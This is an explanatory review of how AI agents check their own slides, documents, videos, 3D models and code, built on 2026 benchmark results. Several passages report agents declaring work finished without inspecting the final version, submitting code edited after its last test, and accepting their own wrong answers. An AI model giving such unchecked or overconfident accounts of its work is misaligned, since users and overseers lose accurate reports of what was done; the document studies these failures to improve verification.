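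The grading starts with a script that tests the file. The file has to parse and render, and it must contain exactly one slide with at least three editable components. GPT-5.6 Luna then compares the slide with the original diagram in three separate rounds. It rejects a slide that depicts a different process, for instance because a step is missing or an arrow is reversed. It also rejects a slide that is badly damaged or illegible, which includes any slide where more than half of the text boxes overflow, overlap or break improperly. A slide that survives at least two rounds gets points for detail, up to 30 for layout, 40 for text and 30 for graphics. With each gate $G$ equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the score is

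$$S = G_{\text{file}} \times G_{\text{process}} \times G_{\text{legible}} \times (S_{\text{layout}} + S_{\text{text}} + S_{\text{graphics}})$$

The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at high effort, scored 77.34 out of 100, and the median configuration scored 24.38. Of the 18,000 slides, 5,714 (31.74%) passed all gates, and only 461 passed with no recorded defects.

Only 71 of the 2,500 files that GPT-6 Astra produced across its five effort settings were invalid, but another 623 were valid and failed a later gate. The gap is much wider for weaker models. At high effort, 98.4% of Claude Sonnet 5's files were valid, but only 12.4% of its slides passed all the gates. Treating a file that opens as proof of a correct slide would have been wrong about seven times out of eight.

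Most rejections were for errors in the process the diagram showed, not for untidy layout, so the 31.74% mainly measures how well agents copy diagrams. One slide by GPT-6 Astra looked convincing at full size, but it replaced the original's U-shaped feedback path below an "Update" block with a short upward arrow. The agent had the correct version only as a picture, so no check on the PowerPoint file alone could have found the mistake. The judge is also imperfect, agreeing with the majority of three human raters on 86.5% of a 200-slide sample. The raters themselves were unanimous on only 81.5%.

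Among the slides that passed the gates, text accounted for 53.0% of the points the judge deducted, graphics for 34.3% and layout for 12.8%. Text is worth more points in the scoring, which probably explains some of its lead. The largest single source of deductions was unexpected wrapping, where a label doesn't fit and breaks onto an extra line. The judge found it in 1,864 slides, almost a third of those that passed, and deducted about three points from each.

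The wrapping result is also more dependable than most of the others. Only 6.8% of the wrapping cases rested on a single round of judging, compared with 73.3% of the cases of faulty spacing between boxes. Text ran outside its box in 658 slides, words were broken in the middle in 434, and text sat on top of a connecting line in 385.

One slide by GPT-5.6 Luna had the right connections, but its labels broke in the middle of words, as in "Small / er / signal". The judge rejected it as illegible in all three rounds. A text extraction tool would presumably have returned "Smaller signal", because the breaks appear only when a program draws the slide.

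The evaluator rendered every slide in LibreOffice, so the exact count of 1,864 might be different in PowerPoint.

### A passed check on a failed task

Narrow checks also mislead agents on tasks with no visual output. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how well a passed check indicates a correct solution in command-line work. Ten models attempted 89 tasks three times each. For each run, other language models located the first point at which the agent had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and ran the official test to see whether the solution was correct when the agent began to check it.

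The agents checked their first complete solution 99.53% of the time, but the checks caught only 61.43% of the wrong solutions. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong in 92.65% of cases. Only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct, ranging from 29.75% for Qwen3.5-9B to 67.32% for Claude Opus 4.8.

A pass still carries some information, and Bayes' rule shows how much:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{correct})\,P(\text{pass} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})\,P(\text{pass} \mid \text{correct}) + P(\text{wrong})\,P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

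On average, about 32% of first solutions were correct. Correct ones passed about 90% of the time and wrong ones about 39%, which gives

$$\frac{0.32 \times 0.90}{0.32 \times 0.90 + 0.68 \times 0.39} \approx 0.52$$

A pass raised the chance that the solution was correct from about 32% to about 52%, and from 49% to 64% for GPT-5.5. A pass is therefore useful evidence but a poor reason to stop working, because many solutions that pass are still wrong.

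These figures cover only the first round of checks on the first complete solution. The agents kept working afterward, and average accuracy rose from 32% to 57% by the end of the runs. Luo and colleagues also counted any successful check as a pass, even one that only confirmed a file existed. They didn't separate narrow checks from thorough ones, so we can't tell from the study how often an existence check in particular misleads an agent. File checks are probably even less reliable for slides, because a thorough test of the file can still miss visual defects.

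Passing a check is stronger evidence of success when the check closely matches the requirement. One of the tasks asked for a mathematical proof in Coq, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The agent's first version failed to compile, so the agent corrected it and compiled it again. If the proof compiles and states the right theorem, the task is essentially done, but no compiler can check whether a slide looks good.

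### What code does catch

Still, a script can find many visual defects with simple geometry. It can detect a logo that is entirely below the page, as the one on the hotel slide almost certainly was, by comparing the logo's top edge with the page's bottom edge. It can also find a blank page by testing whether all the pixels are the same color.

*ReDeck* measures the layout after rendering. If the slides are in HTML, it reads the boxes that the browser has laid out, so it can detect text that overflows a box that seemed large enough in the source code. It checks for overlap, clipping, objects beyond the page edge and poor contrast. It also returns the identifier and position of each failing element, so the agent doesn't have to work out from a screenshot which line of code produced the faulty box.

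A deck can pass these checks and still have visual defects. *ReDeck* accepts a revised deck if it has no more violations than the deck had at the start of the session, so a deck that began with five overlaps can end with five. Overlap is also hard to define, because designers often put text on top of shapes. A caption placed on a photo deliberately can have nearly the same coordinates as one that has slid onto it by accident. *ReDeck* leaves content and design to a separate critic, which examines both the source and the rendered slides. *SeaSlides* leaves visual hierarchy and contrast to its visual review.

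Some requirements are hard to check by looking at the page. *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 210 tasks with Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. Each task has its own script that reads the finished file. In one spreadsheet task, the script requires the cell with the total to contain a suitable formula, and it recalculates the expected result, 9,125, from the data. If an agent types "9125" into the cell instead, the sheet looks the same, but the total won't update when the data changes.

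Similarly, an agent working in PowerPoint can cover an old table with text boxes that look like a new one, and the slide will look right until someone tries to edit the table. In Word, large bold text that only looks like a heading won't appear in the table of contents. The most common type of failure in *DocOps* was a file that looked plausible but broke a requirement of this kind. The best configuration, GPT-5.5 in Codex with a set of document skills, completed only 67.1% of the tasks.

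The scripts were mostly accurate. A doctoral student with experience in document work reviewed 128 of their verdicts and agreed with 122 (95.31%). Of the six errors, three were false passes and three were false failures. Jiang and colleagues also planted five faults, one at a time, in each of 36 correct files, and the scripts caught 174 of the 180.

| Planted fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong content in the requested edit | 35 of 36 |
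| Damaged internal structure, such as a formula or table | 33 of 36 |
| Change to something the agent should have left alone | 34 of 36 |
| Missing file | 36 of 36 |
| Corrupted file with the right extension | 36 of 36 |

The last two rows are easy, since any script that tries to open the file will catch them. On the other three, the scripts caught 102 of 108 (94%), which is still good.

These results provide little evidence about appearance, though, because none of the five categories is a layout fault such as overflowing text, and the task designers deliberately excluded purely aesthetic requests. The reviewer judged whether the edits were complete, the structure correct and the rest of the document intact. In one of the false passes, the agent had put the slides in the right order but had also changed the size of the slide canvas throughout the presentation. The script passed the file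 because it had no test for canvas size. A script can find only the kinds of fault its writer thought of, whereas someone who opens the deck may notice others.

### Which check for which requirement

Developers who grade a lot of agent work often combine coded rules with vision models. In *OS-Helix*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) generated thousands of desktop tasks to train an agent and had a separate agent write a grader for each one. The graders use rules for conditions that code can observe and a vision model for visual conditions that code can't reliably recover. For reinforcement learning, however, they kept only the tasks with purely rule-based graders, so the agent was not rewarded at that stage for anything that can only be checked by looking at an image.

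An agent's work can score differently on programmatic and visual tests. *RecreationWorld* (2026), from Alibaba, has agents rebuild an application after exploring a running copy. Programmatic tests check exact text, the state of the controls and computed values. A vision model judges screenshots for layout, color and drawn content such as charts, which the programmatic interface doesn't expose. Agents that score higher on one kind of test mostly score higher on the other, and GPT-6 Astra leads on both with about 58%. But Claude Opus 5 beats GPT-5.6 Sol by five points on the programmatic tests and trails it by one on the visual tests. One point is too little to show that Sol's interfaces look better, but Opus's clear lead on the programmatic tests evidently doesn't carry over to appearance.

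For slides and documents, the choice comes down to where the evidence for each requirement is:

| Requirement | Check that can settle it |
|---|---|
| The file is there and opens | Code that opens the file |
| A total updates when the data changes | Code that reads the formula and recalculates it |
| Nothing changed except what the user asked for | Code that compares the file before and after |
| Every object is on the page | Code that reads the coordinates |
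| Labels stay inside their boxes | Code that measures the rendered layout, or a look at the render |
| Text is easy to read over a photo | A look at the render |
| The picture shows what the user asked for | A look at the picture alongside the request |
| The arrows match the original diagram | A look at both pictures |

Many ordinary requests, such as changing the body font throughout a deck, need more than one kind of check. *EditPPT* (Kim, Jung and Choo, 2026) tests slide editing with requests like this. The slides that need changes contain an average of 179 shapes per task, and the agent has to tell body text from titles even when both are in ordinary text boxes. Code is better than a viewer at confirming that every body paragraph has the new font and every title has kept the old one, because checking that many shapes by eye is tedious and models that read slides from screenshots remain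 unreliable on fine details of style.

Kim and colleagues grade 157 of their 183 tasks entirely by rules that compare the file before and after the edit. But a new font can be wider than the old one and cause more lines to wrap. Their editing system has an optional check for new visual defects in the rendered slide, but they turned it off for all reported runs. An agent could therefore change the right fonts and get full marks even if the last line of text no longer fits on the slide.

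## Checking parts or earlier versions but not the final output

An agent can look at rendered pages and still deliver one it hasn't seen in its final form, because it opened only some of the pages or kept editing after opening them all. Both are cases of incomplete final inspection, which Liu and colleagues illustrate with the hotel slide.

### Coverage and freshness

A log of the run is enough to measure both problems. Coverage is the share of delivered pages that the agent viewed:

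$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{pages viewed}}{\text{pages delivered}}$$

An inspection is fresh if the agent's last view came after its last write to the file:

$$t_{\text{last view}} > t_{\text{last write}}$$

An image counts as one page, so its coverage is either 0 or 1. Videos have frames instead of pages, and 3D models have viewpoints. An agent can only sample these, so someone has to decide how many are enough.

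An agent can view every page and look again after its last edit, yet still miss the final version of a page. Suppose it makes a 20-slide deck, views every slide, edits slides 4 and 11, views slide 4 again and stops. Its coverage is 100% and its last view came after its last write, but it never saw the final version of slide 11. A stricter measure counts a page only if the agent viewed it after the last write that could have changed it, which gives 19/20 here. If the agent had instead edited the slide master, which sets fonts and positions for the whole deck, all 20 slides might have changed, and viewing only slide 4 afterward would give 1/20.

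The log also has to record both when the program rendered the picture and when the agent opened it. If an agent exports its slides as images, edits the deck and then opens one of the old images, it is looking at an old version. The picture also has to be large enough for the agent to see defects. A sheet of 20 thumbnails may include every slide, but a label that has wrapped onto a second line may be too small to make out.

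### Viewing 5 slides out of 20

Suppose 3 of the 20 slides are defective and the agent views 5 at random. There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 slides from 20, and 6,188 of them include only sound slides:

$$P(\text{sees none}) = \frac{\binom{17}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}} = \frac{6{,}188}{15{,}504} \approx 0.40$$

To see all three defective slides, the agent has to pick them together with 2 of the 17 sound ones:

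$$P(\text{sees all three}) = \frac{\binom{17}{2}}{\binom{20}{5}} = \frac{136}{15{,}504} \approx 0.009$$

The same calculation for other sample sizes gives:

| Slides viewed | Sees no defective slide | Sees at least one | Sees all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 15.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 39.9% | 60.1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 10.5% | 89.5% | 10.5% |
| 15 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 39.9% |
| 19 | 0% | 100% | 85.0% |
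| 20 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Viewing a sample of slides is a reasonable way to find out whether a deck has problems but a poor way to find all of them. If three slides in a 20-slide deck are defective, an agent that views ten at random has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one of them but only about a 10% chance of seeing all three. Seeing one may be enough if the defects have a common cause, such as an overlong footer in the template, because fixing the template fixes every slide. If the defects are unrelated, even an agent that views 19 slides has a 15% chance of missing one.

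Even when the agent views a slide with a defect, it still has to notice the defect and repair it. The invented rates used earlier were 60% for noticing and 70% for repairing. At those rates, an agent that views 5 of the 20 slides has a 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.70, or about 10%, chance of fixing any given defect, compared with 42% if it views all 20.

Real agents probably don't choose slides at random. Slides with tables, charts and long lists have the most text to overflow, so an agent that opens those first should do better than these figures. An agent that opens the first five slides may do worse, since a deck often starts with a title and an agenda, which are hard to get wrong.

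### Sound parts, faulty page

An agent that inspects every picture, chart and text box separately can still produce a bad slide, because it hasn't checked whether they overlap. A slide with 10 objects has 45 pairs that could overlap.

Kim and colleagues define four kinds of defects that a viewer can verify in a rendered slide: content that extends more than one point beyond the page, content hidden behind another shape, overlaps that make the slide harder to read, and text with too little contrast against what is behind it. All four depend on where an object is placed on the slide. A white logo can look fine against the dark background of an image viewer but disappear on a white slide.

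Resizing causes similar problems. If an agent draws a chart 12 inches wide with 12-point labels, the labels are easy to read when it opens the chart. If it then shrinks the chart to 4 inches to fit beside some text, the labels shrink to 4 points. The agent also can't check the layering of objects on a slide, or the order of the slides, by looking at each one separately. A slide that refers to "the three options above" may be fine until the agent moves it ahead of the slide that lists them.

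*SLIDEFORGE* (2026), a system for editing slides, checks its work twice. It first renders each rebuilt component alone and compares it with the same part of the original slide, looking for faults such as overflowing text or a damaged table. After assembly, it renders the full deck and checks readability, layout, layering and consistency of style. It traces any error it finds there to a particular object or relation between objects, so it can repair that part without regenerating the slide.

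The early check is still worth doing, because a damaged table is easier to spot and fix before it is on a crowded slide.

### Edits after the last look

A late edit can spoil parts of a page that the agent has already approved. *Rubrics as Visual-Repair Context for Self-Evolving UI-to-Code Generation* (2026) calls this "visual repair coupling". The positions and sizes of elements on a web page depend on one another, so changing one line of code can change the page in several places. In one example, a model tried to put a gray bar in the right container and introduced errors in the scale of the page, the length of the bar and the background color of another container.

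In the same paper, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 revised web page code for 15 rounds to match a target screenshot. GPT-5.4's score was 2.15 points higher than its first version's at round 2, but 0.20 points lower at round 15. A check at round 2 would have missed this decline.

How much of the layout an edit changes depends on the format. Most objects on a PowerPoint slide have fixed coordinates, so moving one box leaves the others where they were. In a Word document, one extra line on page 2 can push a figure onto the next page and shift every page break after it. An agent therefore has more to recheck after editing a long report than after moving a box on a slide.

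*ReDeck* sends the agent a text report on the rendered layout, and its results were worse when the reports came less often. A vision model measured how free the slides were from serious layout faults. This measure, called the clean rate, was 91.5% with a report after every edit, 87.4% with one after every fourth edit, and 82.1% with one after every eighth. Although the agents received measurements rather than pictures, the problem is the same, because they made several changes based on a description of an earlier layout.

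*ReDeck* also shows that repairs can make a draft worse. Its system has 237 checks of content, layout and design, and normally runs three to five per round. When the researchers ran all 237 every round, the checks flagged more style problems, and the agent's repairs introduced new layout faults. The final clean rate was 62.8%, slightly below the 64.1% before any repairs.

Asking an agent to check its work just before it finishes doesn't guarantee that the final version gets checked, because the check often leads to more edits. Zhang and colleagues tested completion gates, which are harness rules that stop an agent from finishing until it meets a condition. The table shows what seven models did on command-line tasks after three of these gates stopped them from finishing.

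| What the gate told the agent | Further steps (median, by model) | Runs with a later file change |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the changes | 4 to 6 | 38 to 66% |
| Recheck before finishing | 4 to 8 | 57 to 95% |
| Completion rejected | 12 to 19 | 86 to 96% |

Some of these file changes may have been test scripts rather than the solution itself, and the agents may well have checked their edits again. But a harness that requests verification only once doesn't ensure that agents recheck their edits. *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026) describes a harness that requests verification when the agent first tries to finish, then accepts the next attempt whatever the agent has edited in between. This avoids an endless loop of requests, but an agent can find a fault, make a bad repair and finish without looking at the result. Harnesses that track which slides the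 agent has inspected can be stricter.

### Engineering code that changed after testing

The clearest count of late, unchecked edits comes from a study of engineering code. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested six models on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method for calculating things like how a plate bends under load. Each model tried each task five times in each of two harnesses, for 1,020 runs. The agents could run, test and revise their code before submitting.

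In 249 runs, the agent submitted code that failed an independent evaluation. Three language models read the log of each failed run and labeled the weaknesses in the agent's own checks. Their labels matched completely on 104 runs, and a fourth model determined the labels for the other 145.

In 15 of the 249 failed submissions (6.0%), the agent changed its code after testing and didn't check it again. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, passed its own tests on a task about metal that deforms permanently. It then changed how the code updated the permanent strain and submitted the new version untested. The evaluator found that the accumulated strain was negative.

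These cases were far from evenly spread:

| Group | Failed submissions | Changed after testing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleAgent harness | 146 | 14 | 9.6% |
| OpenHands harness | 103 | 1 | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, both harnesses | 68 | 10 | 14.7% |
| The other five models, both harnesses | 181 | 5 | 2.8% |

SimpleAgent, a minimal harness built for the study, accepted a submission only if the agent's most recent program run had ended with exit code 0, but it didn't compare the submitted code with the code that had run. It also kept no files between runs, so the agent presumably had to write out its function again to submit it and could change something in the process. OpenHands agents kept their solution in a file. These differences are only a plausible explanation for the gap, because the harnesses differed in other ways too.

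Hamdi and colleagues also tried a design that closes this gap, in which one agent wrote the code and another tested it. The tester reran its saved tests on each new version, and only the tester could approve the final submission, so the coder couldn't submit an untested last change.

The 6.0% applies only to failed submissions. The analysis left out the 677 successful ones, some of which may also have included harmless late edits. It therefore doesn't show how often agents edit after their last test, or how much a late edit raises the risk of failure. The label also doesn't mean that the late edit caused the failure, though in the strain example it evidently did.

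Poor coverage was about twelve times as common in the same runs, with the judges finding it in 182 of the 249 (73.1%). For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for vibrating solids only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. The ratio may not hold for slides, because an engineering program has unlimited possible inputs and its tests always leave some out, whereas an agent can view all 20 slides of a deck.

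### Missing counts for slides, documents and images

No one seems to have published a count of how often agents check every part of the slides, documents or images they produce, or how often they check the final version. Liu and colleagues give no totals for their category, and *PPTBench*, by Wang and colleagues, uses one-slide tasks, so agents have no other pages to skip. The closest visual evidence is the *CUA-SWE* review of software repairs, in which agents looked at the result after their last edit in slightly over half of the sampled runs.

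For documents, the nearest figure comes from *Agent-R²* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small model to do office work and tested it on the 220 tasks of GDPval. Before training, the model rechecked its deliverable in 0.5% of the tasks where it had written one, which is probably a single task. After training on examples from a stronger model, it did so in 91.7%, and reinforcement learning raised the rate to 95.8%.

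These rates may overstate how often agents check their final output, because a run counts if the agent reopened or inspected the deliverable after any successful write, not necessarily the last one. An agent that writes a report, opens it, rewrites half of it and stops would count as having rechecked. The measure also doesn't account for how many pages the agent opened or require it to view them as images, so extracting the text could count as a check.

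Luo and colleagues found near-universal checking among command-line agents, but one check at any point after the first complete solution was enough to count, so here too the final output may have gone unchecked.

A better measure wouldn't need new experiments. Pan and colleagues already divide each run into phases, and their verification phase starts after the last successful write. The share of runs in which the agent viewed a newly rendered page during that phase would measure how often agents check the final version, and the share of its pages they viewed would measure how much of it they check.

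## When the agent looks and the defect remains

An agent can render the final version of a deck, open every page and still deliver a visible defect. The rendered image may be too small or badly framed to show the defect, the model may miss it, or the model may notice it and make a repair that doesn't work. So it isn't obvious that agents that look more produce better work, and two benchmarks from the second half of 2026 seem to give conflicting results.

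### Inspection counts and scores

In *PPTBench*, where agents rebuild flow diagrams as slides, the agents that inspected more scored higher. Wang and colleagues counted review turns, in which the agent renders or inspects its slide, and revision turns, in which it edits the deck. Across the logs of 27 combinations of model and reasoning effort, the correlation between score and number of review turns was 0.881, but for revision turns it was only 0.255.

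This looks like a strong case for looking, but most of the configurations were the same few models at different effort settings. An agent that thinks harder may look more often and also build a better slide in the first place. Wang and colleagues say themselves that the correlation doesn't show that forcing an agent to inspect its slide would help. The contrast with revisions also mostly disappears when each model is compared only with itself:

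| Model | Score and review turns | Score and revision turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.998 | 0.979 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.955 | 0.798 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.947 | 0.927 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.946 | 0.920 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.922 | 0.913 |

Within one model, almost anything that rises with effort will correlate with the score. Reviewing is less closely linked to score when different models are compared. At maximum effort, Luna reviewed its slide about twice as often as Terra but scored slightly lower (31.02 against 33.46). The analysis also leaves out GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest on the benchmark and rarely checked its output on the visual puzzles.

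Diao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found no such relation in *VibeVideoBench*. They gave nine agent systems 239 requests for videos between 8 seconds and 15 minutes long, such as classroom lessons, data stories and a level of a Super Mario game. Each agent had one hour and had to draw every frame with code, because it had no image or video generator. Programs checked the format of the finished video. Three panels of AI models then judged about 54 specific requirements per task and rated the quality from 1 to 5. The quality ratings, averaged over the panels, ranked the systems in almost the same order as human annotators did.

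The agents viewed frames of their own video in 95% of the runs. But the number of images a system viewed had almost no rank correlation with the quality of its videos (−0.07). GPT-6 Astra viewed the fewest images, a median of 3 per run, and had the best quality rating, 4.13. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash viewed the most, a median of 35, and came fifth with 3.96. With only nine systems, the correlation is very imprecise, and the data are also compatible with a fairly strong relation in either direction. Still, the result suggests that the amount of looking isn't the main difference between good and bad systems.

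Both results can be right, because *PPTBench* mostly compares models with themselves at different levels of effort, while *VibeVideoBench* compares different models, all at their highest effort. Suppose one model would score 80 without looking and another 50, and each look adds 2 points. The stronger model gets 86 with three looks and the weaker one gets 70 with ten, so the model that looks less scores higher even though looking helps both.

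Weaker models may also look more because their drafts have more defects. An agent can stop if the first render is fine, but if it keeps finding faults, it has to look again after every repair. Hard tasks could have a similar effect. Within each system in *VibeVideoBench*, longer runs tended to score lower, probably because difficult videos take longer to make. Someone who compared individual runs might conclude that looking does harm.

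The number of images also doesn't show how much of the video the agent saw. An agent can tile 20 frames into one picture, and three such pictures show more of a video than 35 close-ups of its title. To find out what looking contributes, researchers have to change it and keep everything else the same. VibePrevisBench, for example, took the images away.

### Pictures that don't show the defect

A widescreen slide is 13.33 inches wide, so a render 1,200 pixels wide has 90 pixels per inch. At that size, 12-point text is 15 pixels high, and a caption that runs a twentieth of an inch into the chart below it overlaps the chart by four or five pixels, which is small but visible. If the agent instead views a 1,200-pixel-wide sheet of thumbnails with five slides to a row, each slide is 240 pixels wide. The text is then 3 pixels high and the overlap is less than one pixel, which is too small for any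 model to detect reliably.

An agent that looks at only some frames of a video can also miss what happens between them. Liu and colleagues describe a TOBench run in which MiniMax M2.5 had to use a video to investigate a complaint about a food courier. It opened seven frames, most of them ten seconds apart, and found no evidence of aggressive behavior, although the courier had thrown the food on purpose. Liu and colleagues blame both the gaps between the frames and the model's poor grasp of how events follow one another. The video was an input, but an agent that checks its own animation this way could just as easily miss a title that appears only briefly.

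The most detailed evidence on views comes from 3D modeling. In *3DHarnessBench* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), seven agents rebuilt 100 objects, such as a bird, by writing code for the 3D program Blender. They could always render their own reconstructions, but the team varied what the agents could see of the original object. The table shows how closely the finished shapes matched the originals, with higher numbers for closer matches.

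| Model | One fixed view | Four fixed views | Views the agent chose | Chosen views and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.725 | 0.748 | 0.871 | 0.927 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 0.832 | 0.884 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.715 | 0.745 | 0.823 | 0.879 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.678 | 0.713 | 0.819 | 0.848 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.740 | 0.768 | 0.809 | 0.857 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.728 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.783 |
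| MiniMax M3 | 0.495 | 0.577 | 0.482 | 0.679 |

All seven agents did better with four views than with one. Letting the agents move the camera helped five of them and hurt the other two. MiniMax M3 did worse even though it made 156 calls to Blender per object, more than any other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest, 37, and tended to stop early.

The five agents that improved had both better views and more chances to revise. They were limited to three rounds of refinement with fixed views but had no limit with a movable camera. Opus 5 went from about 4 versions per object to about 17.

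The team then used 10 of the objects to investigate why the two agents had got worse. They first let each agent keep choosing the viewpoint but cleaned up the display before every screenshot, for example by hiding Blender's overlays and turning on full rendering. MiniMax's similarity score rose from 0.37 to 0.61, close to the 0.62 it had achieved with four fixed views, and Gemini's rose from 0.68 to 0.73. When the team instead supplied pictures that Fable 5 had taken of the same objects, Gemini reached 0.76, equal to its score with four fixed views, while MiniMax reached only 0.49. MiniMax's main problem was apparently cluttered or poorly rendered screenshots, while Gemini had also been choosing its views poorly. The sample is small, but MiniMax's gain from the cleaner display is large.

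These views showed the object to be copied, not the agent's own work, so the numbers don't apply to slides. The same problem could still occur if an agent checks a slide using a screenshot of the editing window, where a menu or selection frame may cover part of the page, instead of a clean export that shows everything.

### Defects in plain view

Even when the picture is good, a model can miss what is in it. *PPTBench* indirectly measures how reliably a strong model notices particular layout defects. Its judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, examined each slide in three separate rounds, and for each type of defect, Wang and colleagues report how often the judge recorded it in only one round.

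Suppose every finding is genuine and each round independently notices a defect with probability $q$. Among the defects that at least one round finds, the share that exactly one round finds is

$$\frac{3q(1-q)^2}{1-(1-q)^3}$$

Solving for $q$ gives the last column of this table.

| Defect | Slides | Found in only one round | Implied chance of noticing it per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label wraps onto an extra line | 1,864 | 6.8% | 84% |
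| Text runs outside its box | 658 | 35.7% | 56% |
| Text has the wrong horizontal alignment | 737 | 42.1% | 51% |
| Text overlaps a shape in the diagram | 379 | 43.5% | 49% |
| Word breaks in the middle | 434 | 48.2% | 46% |
| Text overlaps a connecting line | 385 | 55.3% | 40% |
| Text touches an edge | 574 | 62.7% | 34% |
| Boxes have the wrong spacing | 360 | 73.3% | 25% |
| Text has the wrong vertical alignment | 382 | 76.2% | 22% |

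The last column is a rough guide to how repeatable the findings are, not how accurate they are. The true rates could be higher, because some findings may be false alarms and only two rounds counted for some slides. They could also be lower, because defects that all three rounds missed don't appear in the data. The order of the rows is probably more reliable than the percentages. An extra line of text is easy to spot, but any one round catches about half of overlaps and misses most small errors in spacing and alignment.

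Luna also had advantages that an agent checking an ordinary slide lacks. It could compare the slide with the original diagram at full resolution and write scripts to crop and measure both. But it had to watch for well over a hundred types of defect at once, and a model that looks for only one type might do better.

People don't agree on these details either. Three human raters listed the defects in 52 slides that all three had passed, and their lists were identical for only 9 slides. Whether a gap between two boxes counts as a defect is partly a matter of taste, so no reviewer will match everyone's list.

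People and models sometimes disagree about overall quality, not just details. In Diao and colleagues' study, human annotators compared pairs of videos and could mark both as bad. AI judges gave the videos in the pairs marked this way an average of 3.81 out of 5, the same as in the other pairs.

A model that inspects its own work can also be misled again by whatever misled it the first time. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this by having six small open models answer questions about medical images, such as what a finding was or which side of the body it was on. Each model then received the image, the question and its own answer in a fresh conversation, and judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

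To test whether the models were simply lenient judges, the team had every model judge wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, a model's odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was its own. At those ratios, a model that accepts half of another model's errors would accept about 70 to 90% of its own.

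The effect may be milder in larger models. Three of the models that competed in *VibeVideoBench* also served as judges. Two of them rated their own system's videos about 0.2 points higher on a 1-to-5 scale than the other panels did.

When the model had to answer again without seeing its first answer, it repeated the same error or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. The models did take the image into account to some extent, but about equally for mistaken and correct approvals. When Jin and colleagues swapped in a similar picture, the models kept 66.4% of their mistaken approvals and 70.4% of their correct ones.

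What worked better was to turn the answer into a visual test that it could fail. Their method, MirageCheck, applies to answers that the model has already accepted, and has three steps:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. It then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image.
2. In a fresh conversation that contains neither answer, the model looks at the image and records what it sees.
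3. In another fresh conversation, the model gets that record and both answers in random order, and decides which answer the record supports. The original answer stands only if the record supports it.

This table compares the methods' average results across all models and datasets. The last column is calculated from the reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected.

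| Check | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the answer directly | 73% | 84% |
| Answer again without seeing the first answer, then compare | 90% | 95% |
| Describe the image first, then judge the answer | 59% | 74% |
| MirageCheck | 40% | 62% |

MirageCheck is the best of the four at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it still accepts 40% of the wrong answers and rejects 38% of the right ones. In slide work, that many false alarms would cause many unnecessary repairs, some of which would damage good slides.

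The models in this study were small and the images difficult. On samples of general images, the models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often, so a strong model checking a slide should do much better. The idea is still easy to apply. The agent that made the hotel welcome slide concluded that "the presentation looks good", a judgment vague enough to fit almost any slide. If it had rendered the slide and asked how many titles there were and where the logo was, it would probably have found two titles and no logo.

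### Repairs that don't work

A model that notices an error may not be able to fix it. Jin and colleagues also had their models revise their answers over five rounds, using the verdicts as feedback. With direct judging, accuracy fell from 41.20% to 38.58%. With MirageCheck, it ended at 41.27%, so the better check stopped the revisions from lowering accuracy but added almost no correct answers.

In one TOBench task, a rental agent asked Qwen 3.5 Plus, the best model on the benchmark, to put two signatures on a picture of a lease. Each signature had to sit on its own line at the bottom of the page, at a suitable size, without covering any labels. The model kept adjusting the signatures' position and size from turn 5 to turn 40, but both are too large in the final image. The landlord's signature covers printed labels, and the tenant's is far from its line and hides part of the footer.

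Liu and colleagues don't publish the turns in between, so we can't tell whether the agent looked at each attempt. It probably saw that something was wrong, because it kept adjusting for 35 turns. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to poor visual-spatial understanding. The agent stopped with 60 turns left, so it either gave up or mistook the last version for a correct one.

Seeing that a signature is too low is easier than estimating by how many pixels. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that each of two signatures must land within 10 pixels of its line, and the agent's placements are equally likely to miss by any distance up to 40 pixels in either direction. Each signature then lands correctly in 25% of attempts, and both do in about 6%. An agent that moves both signatures every time has a 48% chance of placing both correctly in at least one of ten attempts, and it still has to recognize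 when that happens. If it can tell when one signature is right and leaves that one alone, its chance rises to 89%. An agent that can neither estimate distances nor recognize success can therefore spend many turns on a simple repair.

Measuring would have been more reliable than estimating by eye. A signature line is a long row of dark pixels, so a short script can find its coordinates and calculate where to place the signature. Measurements also helped in *3DHarnessBench*, where all seven agents made their most accurate shapes when they could query the object's dimensions as well as look at it. In a test with 10 objects, Liu, Gong and colleagues gave Opus 5 four fixed pictures, then added measurements of the whole object and its parts. The average shape error, based on squared distances between points on the original and recreated surfaces, fell from 0.0150 to 0.0084. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol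 where the camera had been for each picture reduced the same error from 0.0199 to 0.0077.

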